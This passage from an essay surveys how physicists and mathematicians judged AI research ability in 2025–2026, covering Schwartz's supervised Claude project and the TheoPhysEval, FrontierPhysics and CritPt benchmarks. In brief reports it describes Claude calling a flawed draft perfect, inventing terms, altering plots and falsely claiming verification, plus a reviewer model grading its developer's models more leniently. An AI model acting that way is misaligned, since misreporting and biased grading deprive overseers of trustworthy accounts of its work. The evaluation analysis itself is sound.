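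Schwartz found many of the remaining errors by telling Claude which of his field's standard tests to run, since it could not identify them itself. Each test exposed more bugs. He wrote that a test might take two weeks for a student who didn't know how to do it, but took Claude about five minutes. He also had GPT and Gemini check the calculations, and GPT solved an integral that Claude could not. But in a few places all three models missed terms, so their agreement did not guarantee that a result was right.

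Someone without Schwartz's training could not have done most of this. Within days, a person who knew only how to prompt would have had a paper that looked good but was wrong.

### The second-year rating and the tenfold speed-up

Schwartz concluded from this project that models had reached second-year level by December 2025. He put them at first-year level around August 2025, when GPT-5 could do the coursework for almost any course at Harvard.

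The second-year rating fits the supervision Claude needed, since Schwartz had to check everything, as he would have with a student's first project. But Claude's abilities were much more uneven than a student's. It handed over a complete draft after three days and called it perfect, and it did a two-week check in five minutes, neither of which a student would do. GPT and Gemini also contributed, so the rating describes what three models achieved together with an expert in charge.

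One project is also a small sample. The physicist Douglas Natelson objected on his blog that such tools work best in well-explored areas. In *AI and the practice of theoretical physics* (2026), he mentions a colleague who found them much less effective on little-studied problems in higher dimensions. One of his readers asked how many problems Schwartz had tried before finding one that worked. Claude's success on this one would mean less if there were several.

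Schwartz also estimated that Claude had sped up his research tenfold. He gave two estimates of how long the project would have taken without it:

| Who would have done the work | Estimated time without Claude | Speed-up if Claude took two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz alone | 3–5 months | 6.5–11 |
| Schwartz and a second-year student | 1–2 years | 26–52 |

The tenfold figure is therefore near the top of the range for Schwartz working alone. Natelson took it as a comparison with a human student, but Schwartz's own estimates imply a much larger figure for that comparison.

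Both baselines are estimates, because nobody did the calculation without Claude. The speed-up figures also compare calendar time, and a professor doesn't work on one paper full-time. If Schwartz could spend 36.6% of a forty-hour week on research, three to five months would contain about 190 to 320 research hours. That percentage is the average for researchers in the SciNet estimates that Anthropic used. Since he spent roughly 55 hours supervising Claude, the speed-up would be between 3.5 and 6 times. He did the project in the last two weeks of December, when he presumably had fewer classes and meetings than usual.

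Claude very probably saved Schwartz time. The developers in METR's study overestimated their speed-up by a factor of about 1.5, and if Schwartz made an error of that size, he was still nearly seven times as fast in calendar time. But he had chosen a task with a known method and a clear endpoint, and he did not claim to be finishing papers ten times as often. When people asked why he wasn't writing a paper every two weeks, he said he was trying ambitious problems and most of them failed.

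### The forecast for March 2027

Schwartz expected models to reach the level of a new PhD or a postdoctoral researcher by about March 2027, and he called this a "blunt extrapolation". It is a line through two points. If models went from first-year to second-year level in four months, and continued to gain a year of graduate school every four months, their level m months after August 2025 would be

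L = 1 + m/4.

March 2027 is 19 months after August 2025, so L would be 5.75, near the end of a typical American doctorate.

Small changes to the first point change the forecast substantially. If earlier reasoning models could already do most of the coursework in April 2025, the step to second-year level would have taken eight months instead of four. At that rate, models would reach 5.75 in June 2028, fifteen months later than Schwartz predicted. The two points also measure different things, since the first is based on GPT-5 doing coursework and the second on Claude completing a supervised project with tools.

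The larger problem with a straight-line projection is that the steps on the scale are not equal. Moving from courses to guided projects takes technical skill and persistence, but moving on to independent research takes what Schwartz calls "taste", a sense of which directions might lead somewhere. He wrote that models still lacked it. Projecting a straight line means assuming that they will acquire taste as fast as they acquired technical skill.

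Schwartz's other statements from the same period are less precise. In the abstract for his March 2026 talk, *10,000 Einsteins*, he wrote that models rivaled strong undergraduates and in many ways acted like capable graduate researchers. Chua (2026), in *Is 'vibe physics' the future?*, reports that Schwartz predicted in the talk that models would surpass human intelligence in five years. His evidence was that the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, was growing about tenfold each year. But a model with ten times as many parameters isn't ten times as good at physics.

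### Karch's use of AI in May and November

Five months after Schwartz's experiment, Distler (2026), a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, was much less impressed. He wrote in *Code* on 16 May that he had been trying Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. In physics, he was most impressed that it once replied that it did not know an answer.

Four days later he added a comment about a project with Andreas Karch, a physicist at the same university. They needed to evaluate a set of Feynman diagrams, which represent the terms of a calculation in quantum field theory. Karch had been trying to get Claude to do it, and the results were "nothing short of hopeless". Distler found this remarkable because ordinary software had been able to do such calculations for decades. He decided to do the whole calculation himself.

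This seems to contradict Schwartz, who had given an older Claude model a second-year rating. But Schwartz's models had also failed when he simply asked for the finished paper. He got a correct result only after weeks of planning, checks and corrections by someone who already knew the method. Distler didn't describe how Karch had prompted Claude or how long he had tried, so the difference between the two reports may come more from supervision than from the models' ability. The reports also show that a career-stage rating predicts little about a particular task, since Claude derived a new formula for Schwartz but couldn't do a routine calculation for Karch.

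Distler found Claude extremely good at programming when a project came with automatic tests. Without them, it could make serious mistakes. In one program, Claude copied a piece of text with a command that also changed the encoding, which caused a crash on unusual characters. Physicists seldom have an automatic test for a new calculation, so somebody has to check the work, as Schwartz did.

By the autumn, Karch's AI agents were "pretty much running 24 hours a day", he told Kagan-Kans (2026) in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. GPT-6 Astra had found a subtle mistake in an answer he had written for a physics benchmark, and he was now giving it one of his old papers a day to check. It returned comments on almost all of them.

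Better models may not fully explain why Karch's behaviour changed so much in six months. He used Claude in May and an OpenAI model in November, and his task changed from evaluating diagrams to looking for mistakes in finished papers. AI help with the second task is more readily useful, because Karch can ignore false alarms about a paper he knows well. The model had comments on nearly every paper, but it may not have found an error in each one. The cleanest comparison would be to give Astra the diagrams that Claude failed to evaluate in May.

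### What other physicists reported in 2026

Schwartz's own use also grew from the four or five simultaneous projects he had described in the essay. 果壳's *数学已被AI攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), a Chinese account of the interviews by Kagan-Kans, reports that during an interview in October Schwartz counted 20 sessions on his computer, each working on a different problem with 10 to 20 agents. His new forecast was that by the summer of 2027 AI would be able to do most of the creative steps and write papers from start to finish, and that a year later people would no longer understand what it was doing.

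The most eminent users described more modest help. Juan Maldacena, who wrote the most cited paper in theoretical physics, thanked OpenAI's models in two papers in 2026. He told Kagan-Kans that he used AI "to do some calculations, search the literature", and that more and more physicists were finding it useful for calculations that might once have been too long. Edward Witten, the most cited living theorist, has credited Claude Opus in recent papers. Neither compared the models to a researcher at a particular career stage in these remarks. But their acknowledgements are good evidence that the models are useful for serious research, because neither man needs the publicity and both credited the models in papers that other experts will read closely.

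Emre Onur Kahya, a physicist in Istanbul, had a more solid baseline than Schwartz's because he had actually done the work without AI. In October he wrote that Claude Opus 5.5 had reproduced the core of his doctoral thesis in ten hours. That work had taken him a year and 500 pages of hand calculation, although he was learning the methods as he went. The comparison overstates Claude's ability if his results were in its training data, and theses often are.

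Alex Lupsasca, who studies black holes, changed his mind about AI earlier than most. According to OpenAI's *How Alex Lupsasca learned to trust AI for real physics* (2026), he tried ChatGPT in early 2025 and found it good for paperwork and tidying prose, but not for physics. Later, ChatGPT took seconds to derive the strength of a magnetic field at the edge of a black hole, which might have taken a beginning graduate student hours.

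Lupsasca then gave GPT-5 Pro a harder problem from his own research. After months of direct work, he had recently discovered hidden symmetries in an equation for how a black hole responds to tides. The model found the same symmetries in about 18 minutes, with what OpenAI calls minimal guidance. The result is impressive if the answer was not online. But Lupsasca already knew that this equation had symmetries worth looking for, and choosing which equation to examine was part of the original discovery.

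Antoine Tilloy, a theorist who works on quantum physics, makes the strongest claim. In *The short age of dragon riders*, Tilloy (2026) gives his view that since about August 2026 the public models, given the right tools, have been better than most theoretical physicists, himself included, at most technical tasks. He counts among these tasks most of what doctoral students in his field used to do day to day. If he is right, the technical part of Schwartz's forecast came true about seven months early.

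Tilloy adds that people who deny the progress either haven't tried hard enough with the latest models or are blinded by their ego. This makes his claim hard to test, because he can blame any bad result on the person reporting it. Distler and Karch, who are experts, saw Claude fail on a standard problem in May, but Tilloy is writing about models released since then.

The number of new papers gives a rough check on all these accounts. 果壳 reports that researchers posted about 30% more papers on high-energy theory to the preprint server arXiv between January and October 2026 than in the same months of 2025, and that the largest annual rise in the previous twenty years had been 8%. AI is the most likely cause of the rise, but it is far from a tenfold increase. If about 3% of theorists, or one in thirty, wrote ten times as many papers and everybody else carried on as before, total output would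 rise by 30%.

Many more people than that use AI, so most must be either gaining much less than tenfold or spending the gain on harder problems, as Schwartz says he does. A count of papers also doesn't measure their quality. Schwartz thought that many of the new ones were poorly written but probably sound, though there are too many to read for anyone to be sure.

### Ties to AI companies

| Physicist | Judgement | Model | Tie to an AI company |
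|---|---|---|---|
| Lupsasca, 2025 | Found in 18 minutes what had taken him months | GPT-5 Pro | Later joined OpenAI |
| Schwartz, December 2025 | Second-year graduate student | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic published his essay and has given him extra use of its models |
| Distler, May 2026 | Hopeless at one calculation | Claude, probably Opus 4.7 | None stated |
| Karch, November 2026 | Has something to say about almost every old paper | GPT-6 Astra | Free high-tier subscription from OpenAI |
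| Tilloy, November 2026 | Better than most theorists at technical tasks | Public models since August 2026 | None stated |

Three of the four favourable reports come from people with ties to the company whose model they praise. Natelson made this point about Schwartz, whose essay on Anthropic's website ends by urging students to buy a $20 subscription. But the essay also gives the most damaging account of Claude's faults in this group. It lists invented terms, altered plots and false claims of verification, most of which an advertisement would have left out. Schwartz's ties to Anthropic are more likely to have affected his overall estimates, such as the tenfold speed-up, than his record of what went wrong.

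Lupsasca has the closest tie to OpenAI, which employed him. The company says his enthusiasm led him to join, so he had changed his mind before then. But OpenAI published this story after he joined and had good reason to choose a flattering one.

Companies also look for people who already like their products. When Anthropic asked Schwartz what he would do with more computing power, he said he didn't know and would have to try, and the company gave it to him. The gift may not have changed his opinion, but it lets him run hundreds of agents, which few physicists could afford. His experience in October is therefore a poor guide to what a colleague on an ordinary subscription can expect.

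### Whether choosing problems is still the human part

Most of these physicists agree that people are still better at deciding what to work on, an ability Schwartz calls taste. Tilloy says that models carry out a clear goal beautifully but are worse than the best researchers at finding good questions and getting out of dead ends. Matthew Ginsberg, who works at Google DeepMind but was speaking for himself, went further at the same March meeting as Schwartz, arguing that language models give the consensus answer to a hard question, whereas the best physicists give a different one. Chua quotes him as saying that asking questions was, so far, "100% our domain".

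The successes described above do not test this view, because nobody asked a model to find a problem worth solving. Schwartz chose the Sudakov shoulder, Lupsasca chose his equation, and Kahya chose a thesis he had finished years before. The AI ideas in the experiment by Si and colleagues did lose their early lead once researchers tried them, which fits with a lack of taste, but they came from a 2024 model.

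Physicists have started to keep their ideas secret, which is better evidence because they would have little reason to hide questions that models could easily think of themselves. Karch said that anyone who hears a colleague's idea can immediately set agents to work on it, so people with a big idea have to be more careful about whom they tell. Janna Levin, an astrophysicist at Barnard College, says little about her current work for the same reason. *Определена отрасль знаний, где ИИ бессилен* (Чанг, 2026), a Russian translation of a *New York Times* report, describes her fear that somebody will type a few prompts into a new model and publish first.

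Taste plausibly improves more slowly than technique because models learn best from tasks where a computer can check the answer. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson says this is why they mastered mathematics and programming first, and some physicists he knows put physics six to twelve months behind mathematics. No program can check whether a question was worth asking, and for the deepest problems even the answer is hard to check. Daniel Harlow, a physicist at MIT, told the interviewers that nobody can provide a machine-verified certificate for a theory of quantum gravity, which would unite the theories of gravity and particles.

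In October, an OpenAI model proved that pure Yang–Mills theory, a simplified theory of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically sound in four dimensions. A group led by the Nobel laureate David Gross confirmed the 1,147-page proof. Physicists admired the technique but had long assumed the result was true, and Karch wrote that none of them cared. 果壳 reports that, as of mid-November, no major discovery in physics was due to AI.

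Models have not made a major discovery partly because new theories need experiments. Marcela Carena, who directs the Perimeter Institute in Canada, pointed out that a theory can be consistent and still fail to describe nature. Karch likewise said that fundamental physics was short of experiments, not ideas. A model with excellent taste would face the same shortage, so the absence of a major discovery is weak evidence that models lack taste.

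Few of these physicists expect the human advantage to last. In March, Schwartz and Ginsberg disagreed about nearly everything, but both thought AI might learn to ask good questions within a decade. By October, Schwartz had shortened that estimate to the following summer.

### What physicists want from AI

Physicists with similar views of what the models can do differ on whether to welcome them. Igor Klebanov of Princeton University told the *New York Times* that his students talk to AI around the clock and are too excited to sleep properly. Michael Brenner, a Harvard professor who also leads AI research for science at Google, wished he could be a graduate student again. Other physicists avoid the models because they don't want to help train them.

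Much of the worry is about those same students. Young theorists used to make their names and develop their intuition through long calculations. Karch said that students come to understand the concepts after working through enough mechanical problems, and he did not see how anyone could skip that stage. Suvrat Raju, a theorist in Bengaluru, has stopped taking on doctoral students until he has a better idea of what awaits them. Distler, by contrast, had refused in May to hand his tedious diagrams to a student because he thought students should get the stimulating parts of a project. He would presumably have been glad to leave the rest to a machine that could do it.

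Several of the physicists also considered whether they would accept the end of human physics in exchange for a theory of quantum gravity. Schwartz said he would, joking that it meant selling his soul to the devil. Maldacena thought it didn't matter who produced the knowledge as long as people could still understand it. Harlow would refuse. He did not regret the loss of long calculations, but he said he probably wouldn't look at the theory and would play the piano in a bar instead.

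## Tests on unpublished physics problems

In October 2026 a group of physicists reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved 49 of 50 research-level problems with unpublished answers. In November another group reported that the model had succeeded in fewer than a quarter of its attempts at whole research projects. Each group gave every model the same tasks, so these results are easier to compare across models than the experiences of individual physicists. The scores differ mainly because the October problems required a specified calculation, while in the November projects agents also had to choose a method and judge whether their results were right.

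### How physicists built TheoPhysEval

Around May 2026, Suvrat Raju, the theorist in Bengaluru, gave a leading model a problem that he had solved but never published. According to Kagan-Kans, the model got it wrong but did better than Raju expected, so he and a colleague decided to build a proper test. Physicists in many fields contributed problems (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026, *TheoPhysEval*). Each problem had to relate to current research and have an answer that was easy to check, hard to guess and impossible to look up.

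These conditions ruled out the most interesting problems, because a physicist with an important new result will want to publish it. Some contributors offered calculations from their notes that they had never written up. More often, they changed a calculation from one of their recent papers enough that the published answer was no help. The contributor could then adapt existing code, but anyone else would have to find the paper, reconstruct the calculation and modify it. Supervisors often set exercises like this for students starting research, so the problems are close to the second-year projects on Schwartz's scale.

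A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI, and an expert in a neighbouring field much longer. Contributors supplied the hardest problems they could. The organisers kept problems that AI could already solve, because they wanted the set to represent real calculations. Topics range from microbes to black holes, but coverage is uneven because the organisers mostly invited people they knew and some fields produce checkable calculations more readily than others. Quantum field theory has seven problems and particle physics only two.

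The answers were unpublished, but a few contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so Chandra and colleagues could not rule out leaks.

Answers also had to be in a form that a computer could grade. Physicists usually give a result as a formula, and the same formula can take many forms. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, give an example from another benchmark, PHYBench, which asks for the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P. A model's answer and the official one were equal:

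P/(3√6) = √6·P/18

PHYBench's automatic grader still gave the model zero, because it compared the written form of the expressions. Chandra and colleagues avoided this by giving the agents values for the quantities in a formula, along with some irrelevant values, and asking for a number. One problem originally asked for a formula for the rate at which axions, hypothetical particles, turn into light inside a solid. The final version gives two axion masses and the properties of the solid, and asks for the rate for each mass.

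A model can occasionally reach the right number by faulty reasoning, and this method would not detect that. First Proof, a similar challenge in mathematics, has people assess whole proofs. Chandra and colleagues say that in their experience Astra often gets the intermediate physics right as well.

### One problem from start to finish

One of the problems is to find a Page time, the moment when the entropy of a black hole's radiation stops rising. The black hole is a "black string", which extends along an extra dimension between two surfaces called branes, each tilted 18 degrees from the vertical.

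Physicists can find the entropy by comparing the areas of two surfaces. One passes through the black hole's horizon, and its area A₁ grows with time. The other ends on a brane, and its area A₂ stays constant. The smaller area determines the entropy, so the Page time t is when the two become equal:

A₁(t) = A₂

The prompt is only two sentences long and doesn't explain any of this. An agent would be expected to proceed as follows:

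1. Find an earlier paper by Raju, Karch and others that solves a similar problem in five-dimensional spacetime.
2. Adapt its equations to four dimensions.
3. Solve the new equations by computer, since they have no exact solution. They also break down at the ends of the range, so the agent has to use an approximation there. It then guesses a missing starting value, follows the solution across the range, and adjusts the guess until the other end comes out right.
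4. Compare the areas and work out the time.

Raju had worked on the original paper and still needed about a day for the new version. He and his colleagues estimate that, before modern agents existed, the few other people with the right background would have needed several days.

Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 solved this problem both with and without web access. Two weaker agents, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.3, used formulas from the earlier paper without adapting them to four dimensions. Without web access, these two agents and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash calculated the lengths of curves instead of the areas of surfaces. An expert would probably have noticed either mistake quickly.

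### Scores with and without web access

Each agent attempted the 50 problems on two tracks. On both, it could write and run programs on a small virtual computer, usually for up to eight hours per problem. On the "realistic" track it could also search the web, as a physicist's assistant normally would. The "isolated" track had no web search, so it tested what the model had learned in training and could reconstruct.

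| Agent | With web access | Without web access | Average cost per problem, with web access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 92% | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92% | 92% | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68% | 62% | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 54% | 50% | $0.75 |
| GLM-5.3 | 42% | 52% | $1.80 (average of both tracks) |

Removing web access made surprisingly little difference, given how many problems depend on formulas from particular papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. The papers don't contain the answers, so this is not contamination in the usual sense, but it does mean that a model can start on a specialist's problem without doing the reading a person would need.

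Astra solved three fewer problems without web access, and it wrongly declared two of those three impossible. This drop could be due to chance. The two runs differed only on these three problems, and if web access made no difference, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that all three differences favoured the run with web access.

GLM-5.3 did worse with web access, largely because of a sign error. Four of the problems form a linked set about how electrons behave in atoms and solids. On the realistic track, the agent made the error early in its analysis and failed all four, which lowered its score by eight percentage points.

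Each agent attempted each problem only once per track, so luck affects Astra's 98% too. If an agent solves a share p of such problems in the long run, the chance that it gets at least 49 out of 50 is

p⁵⁰ + 50·p⁴⁹·(1 − p).

For p = 0.9, this is only 3.4%, so the usual 95% interval for Astra's true rate runs from roughly 90% to nearly 100%. The formula assumes the problems are independent, but the linked set shows they are not quite independent. The interval also does not account for errors in the answer key.

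No agent solved the remaining problem, which is to find a differential equation that would produce a given curve. The intended equation includes fractional derivatives, which generalise ordinary ones, and a term that depends on the curve's height one unit of time earlier. Chandra and colleagues admit that this plays on the meaning of "differential equation". In a separate chat, Astra guessed the right kind of equation but did not find the right numbers.

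### Errors in the answer key

The test became too easy while its organisers were still building it. In a September talk, Raju reported preliminary results in which leading models solved about 60% of the problems. When the full set was ready, Astra solved nearly 90%.

The organisers then showed Astra the human solutions to the problems it had apparently failed and asked where it had gone wrong. Astra replied that the mistakes were in the human solutions. The physicists who had written those solutions rechecked them, found subtle errors and corrected them, which brought Astra's score to 49. The economist Alex Tabarrok considered Astra's reply the most remarkable part of the story, as his title, *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, suggests (Tabarrok, 2026).

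If "nearly 90%" means 44 problems, the physicists had to correct five answers, so they had got about one in ten of their own problems wrong. Chandra and colleagues write that some models may already be better than the best researchers at concrete calculations, and this error rate is the closest thing in the study to a human score. The physicists would probably have checked their answers more carefully before publishing, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to them.

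The wrong answers may also have counted against models in September, so the 60% was probably too low and the jump to 98% overstates how much the models improved that autumn. The set of problems had also changed.

Correcting the answer key only where Astra disagreed with it could also bias the result, because such corrections can raise Astra's score but never lower it. If Astra and a physicist had made the same mistake, nobody would have had a reason to check the answer. A physicist might also accept an argument from Astra that was persuasive but wrong.

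Chandra and colleagues dealt with part of this problem. They consulted the experts before changing an answer rather than simply accepting Astra's version. After the final runs, an automated analysis of the answers found two prompts that left a convention unspecified, so the researchers accepted the agents' different choices. They also published the problems and warned readers that other ambiguities might remain. But they do not describe a blind recheck of the answers that Astra had matched, which would have been the best way to find shared mistakes.

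The published grades suggest that any bias is small. Opus 5.5, which comes from a different company, reached the accepted answer on 48 of Astra's 49 problems in at least one of its two runs. The exception is a problem about an infinite series for π. Two models trained on the same literature could share some mistakes, and so could a model and a physicist who had used AI to solve the problem, but either pair is much less likely to reach the same wrong number dozens of times.

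Raju told Kagan-Kans that there would be no second version. The contributors had already given him their hardest problems, and he thought the test had reached "the ceiling of well-defined calculations that people can do". Only open research remained, where nobody has an answer to grade against.

### Whole projects in FrontierPhysics

*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research projects instead of single calculations. It used 56 tasks from 42 physicists, selected from 182 submissions. Each task was based on a project the physicist had carried out, which had to represent at least two weeks of work. The projects took more than 8,000 hours in total, an average of at least 143 hours each.

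An agent receives a short brief, like the instructions a professor might give at the start of a project, and has up to ten hours to search the literature, choose a method, do the work and write a paper. The brief does not specify how to solve the problem, and reviewers checked that it left out anything a competent researcher should be able to work out.

To pass, an attempt must get every numerical result right and meet every requirement that the physicist who set the task considers essential. A program checks the numerical results. A separate agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, then checks the paper and the record of the work against the requirements. Further criteria affect a quality score but not the pass rate.

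You and colleagues tested 22 models in 26 configurations, with three attempts at each task. Opus 5.5 did best, passing 46 of its 168 attempts, and Astra passed 39. The difference between them is small enough to be due to chance. The five models that took both tests all did far worse on whole projects:

| Model | TheoPhysEval, with web access | FrontierPhysics, numerical results correct | FrontierPhysics, passed |
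|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92% | 45.8% | 27.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 39.3% | 23.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 42% | 7.1% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 54% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68% | 7.7% | 0.0% |

These scores are low, but they have risen quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol, which preceded Astra, passed 7.1% of its attempts, and Claude Opus 5 passed 9.5%. The pass rate roughly tripled in one generation at both OpenAI and Anthropic, on the same tasks and with the same grader.

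### Why the two tests give such different scores

The strict pass rule explains only part of the gap. If FrontierPhysics counted just the numerical results, as TheoPhysEval does, Astra's score would rise from 23.2% to 39.3%, still 59 points below its score on TheoPhysEval.

Length matters too, because a long project offers more opportunities to go wrong. An average of 143 hours is about 18 eight-hour days. If a project were simply 18 one-day problems in a row, and an agent had to get each one right, its chance of success would be

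0.98¹⁸ ≈ 0.70

with Astra's measured success rate on TheoPhysEval. But if its true rate were 90%, near the bottom of the 95% interval, the chance would be only 0.90¹⁸, or about 0.15. Astra's 39.3% for correct results lies between these figures, so this calculation can't show whether projects are harder in kind or merely longer.

In an earlier round of tests, the physicists who had set the tasks examined all of Astra's attempts and labelled the causes of its 143 recorded failures. A failure could have more than one cause. Lack of rigorous reasoning contributed to 48% of the failures, poor physical intuition to 34%, weak use of the literature to 27%, and not following the instructions to 26%. Missing knowledge and wrong calculations were less common causes, though TheoPhysEval mostly tests knowledge and calculation.

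A typical lapse in rigour was circular checking, where an agent tested its result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption, so the check passed despite the error. Claude had a similar weakness when Schwartz supervised it, but he could spot results that looked too good. An agent in FrontierPhysics works alone, so nobody corrects it partway through.

The agents' poor intuition affected their practical decisions. Some understood every source of error in an experiment but couldn't tell which one mattered most. Others kept adjusting the wrong setting when a program failed. TheoPhysEval seldom requires such decisions, because the contributor has already chosen the system, the approximation and the quantity to calculate.

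The physicists found that the graders had wrongly failed nine of Astra's 168 attempts in that round, and correcting these errors raised its pass rate from 14.9% to 20.2%. You et al. fixed the faulty tasks and repeated or regraded the affected attempts. Such errors are therefore too few to explain the gap.

The reviewing agent could also favour models from its own developer. When You and colleagues used Opus 5.5 as the reviewer instead, it agreed with the original reviewer on almost all of Astra's attempts but was more lenient towards other Claude models. Opus 5.5 came first even when an OpenAI model was the reviewer, so favouritism doesn't explain its lead.

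The results show that agents seldom match what the original researcher wanted, but not how far they fall short of a typical physicist, because You and colleagues do not compare them with other physicists given the same brief. A good researcher might also overlook a paper that the contributor considered essential, or misread a short instruction. The contributors' own papers scored 96.2% on the criteria for manuscripts, but the contributors had also written those criteria.

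The choice of tasks may also have made FrontierPhysics harder. Contributors had to run several agents on a task and analyse their failures before the organisers would accept it, and they would have had little to analyse if the agents solved it every time. However, the research behind 18 of the tasks had already appeared in papers, which could have helped the agents.

### CritPt, a test that stalled

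Chandra and colleagues found it odd that models scored higher on their problems than on those in other collections, because they thought their problems were more advanced on average. Some older tests, such as TPBench, mix research-level problems with simpler ones. The comparison with CritPt is the most puzzling, because the same models that did so well on TheoPhysEval appeared to fail most of CritPt.

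CritPt consists of 71 unpublished challenges modelled on a beginner's first research project. More than 50 physicists wrote them, and Epoch AI reports that each received over 40 hours of expert review on average. The testing firm Artificial Analysis has tested successive models on 70 of them, so CritPt is one of the few fixed physics tests with results from several model generations.

When the test appeared, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, one of the best models at the time, scored only 9.1%, according to The Decoder. Hugging Face's *physics-intern* later reported 30.6% for GPT-5.5 Pro. In September 2026, Sous wrote in *Is Physics Dead?* that GPT-6 Astra did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Fable 5.2 currently leads with 35.7%, according to Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark*.

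| Model, in order of release | Score on the original CritPt |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.7% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | No more than about 32% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 35.7% |

Scores in this table more than tripled and then almost stopped rising. Astra passed three times as many attempts on FrontierPhysics as its predecessor, an improvement this table doesn't show.

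Faults in the test and its grading are a better explanation. Ansari and colleagues asked physicists at Yale University to examine 56 of the challenges, and the physicists found 21 faulty. One challenge asked for the energy of a system of interacting spins but didn't say which of two common conventions to use. The conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four, so a correct calculation could be marked wrong.

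The physicists worked out their own answers because they did not have access to the official ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% against these answers on the 56 challenges as originally worded, and 87.5% after the physicists repaired the faulty challenges and dropped two.

Faulty wording therefore can't explain most of the gap between 32.3% and 82.6%, and neither can the choice of challenges. Even if Sol had failed all 14 challenges that the physicists left out, it would have scored 66% on the full set (0.826 × 56/70). Ansari and colleagues suspect the original grading was faulty, because they had found similar faults in other benchmarks.

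Tools probably account for some of the gap as well. Artificial Analysis ran Sol without an agent's tools, whereas Ansari and colleagues ran it as an agent with them. Hugging Face built an agent around Gemini 3.1 Pro and raised its CritPt score from 17.7% to 31.4% under the original grading. Without the official answers, nobody outside the CritPt team can tell how much of Sol's improvement came from tools and how much from better grading.

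CritPt now has a revised version, in which models can run code. The original is still a useful warning that a faulty benchmark can stop separating models long before any model scores close to 100%.

Problems like these are common. Ansari and colleagues examined 308 apparent errors on six physics benchmarks and attributed only 19 of them to the model. Model errors probably make up a larger share of wrong answers in general. On four of the benchmarks, the physicists checked only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, and a question that a strong model always fails is more likely than most to be faulty. Like TheoPhysEval's corrections, this approach also misses cases where a model matched a wrong reference answer. On CritPt, however, they checked all 56 challenges, regardless of how Sol had done.

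The model's real mistakes were often careless. In one problem, Sol got the physics right and correctly found the numbers 48, 16 and 128, but it answered a slightly different question. Instead of adding the numbers to get 192, it added 1/48, 1/16 and 1/128 on all four attempts.

### Why high scores have not brought breakthroughs

Chandra and colleagues attribute the lack of a breakthrough to how late calculation comes in physics research. Physicists first need a theory, then a good question about it, and then a way to turn that question into a calculation. In TheoPhysEval, other people had already done all this before the agents started.

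Sous, who took part in the Yale study, cites Robert Laughlin's 1983 explanation of the fractional quantum Hall effect, a strange behaviour of electrons in a magnetic field. A direct calculation would have involved far more interacting electrons than any computer could handle. Laughlin instead guessed a formula for the electrons' combined state that had the right symmetry, and he later shared a Nobel Prize for the work. Astra could probably check such a guess today, but a high score on TheoPhysEval is not evidence that Astra could have come up with the formula.

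Chandra and colleagues have found that current agents also seem to be bad at switching to a simpler problem that is still interesting, as physicists often do when a problem is too hard. When asked to suggest new problems, the agents concentrated on details that a person might find dull. Chandra and colleagues say that these impressions, which they couldn't measure, come from experience and conversations, and that other researchers may have seen something different.

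FrontierPhysics supports this explanation only in part. Poor intuition contributed to about a third of Astra's failures there, but lack of rigour contributed to nearly half. Lack of rigour is a weakness in carrying out research rather than in choosing what to study, so an agent with excellent taste would still need someone to check its work.

Ansari and colleagues tried a more direct test by setting GPT-based agents to work on several open problems in theoretical physics. The same kind of agent had succeeded on unsolved problems in mathematics, but the agents made much less progress in physics and did not fully solve any of the problems. The sample was small, but unlike the benchmarks, this test gave the agents a chance to discover something.

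Models could not have made a major discovery on TheoPhysEval, even with a perfect score, because its organisers had advised contributors to publish important results rather than donate them. Astra had also been available for only about six weeks when the results appeared, so a physicist who began an ambitious project with it on the first day might well not have finished. Chandra and colleagues expect agents like Astra to speed up discovery in the near future, provided that people continue to guide them.

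## Mathematicians' assessments from GPT-4 to the proofs of 2026

In 2024 Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared OpenAI's o1 with a mediocre graduate student. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proofs of 2026 ended most of the doubt about whether AI could do research mathematics, but they did not make mathematicians happier about it, and some who rate the models most highly are grieving.

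### Tao and Aaronson from 2023 to 2025

Tao was sceptical of AI at first, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. But in 2023, the year GPT-4 came out, he predicted that AI would be a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research by 2026.

The following year, he rated o1 far below the level he had forecast. Daily Maverick (2026) quotes him as saying it felt like advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". This doesn't contradict his forecast, which was about models that did not exist yet. But an adviser has to read everything a mediocre student writes, whereas co-authors often rely on each other's work, so models had to become more reliable as well as more able for the forecast to come true.

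The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson noticed a large improvement in 2025, when GPT-5 helped him with a proof. He had tried reasoning models from a year earlier on similar problems and found them much less useful, a more direct comparison of two generations than most accounts give.

Other mathematicians had a similar surprise that year at a meeting in Berkeley, where about 35 of them tried to write the hardest mathematics benchmark yet. Each brought one or two "research-level" problems. A graduate student who took part recalls in *Early-stage mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026) that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini solved many of the problems within 15 minutes. Until then, the student had used ChatGPT mostly to correct grammar. However, a computer could check the answers, so a model could score without proving anything, whereas most of a mathematician's research consists of proofs.

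### Fortnow and Hairer in February 2026

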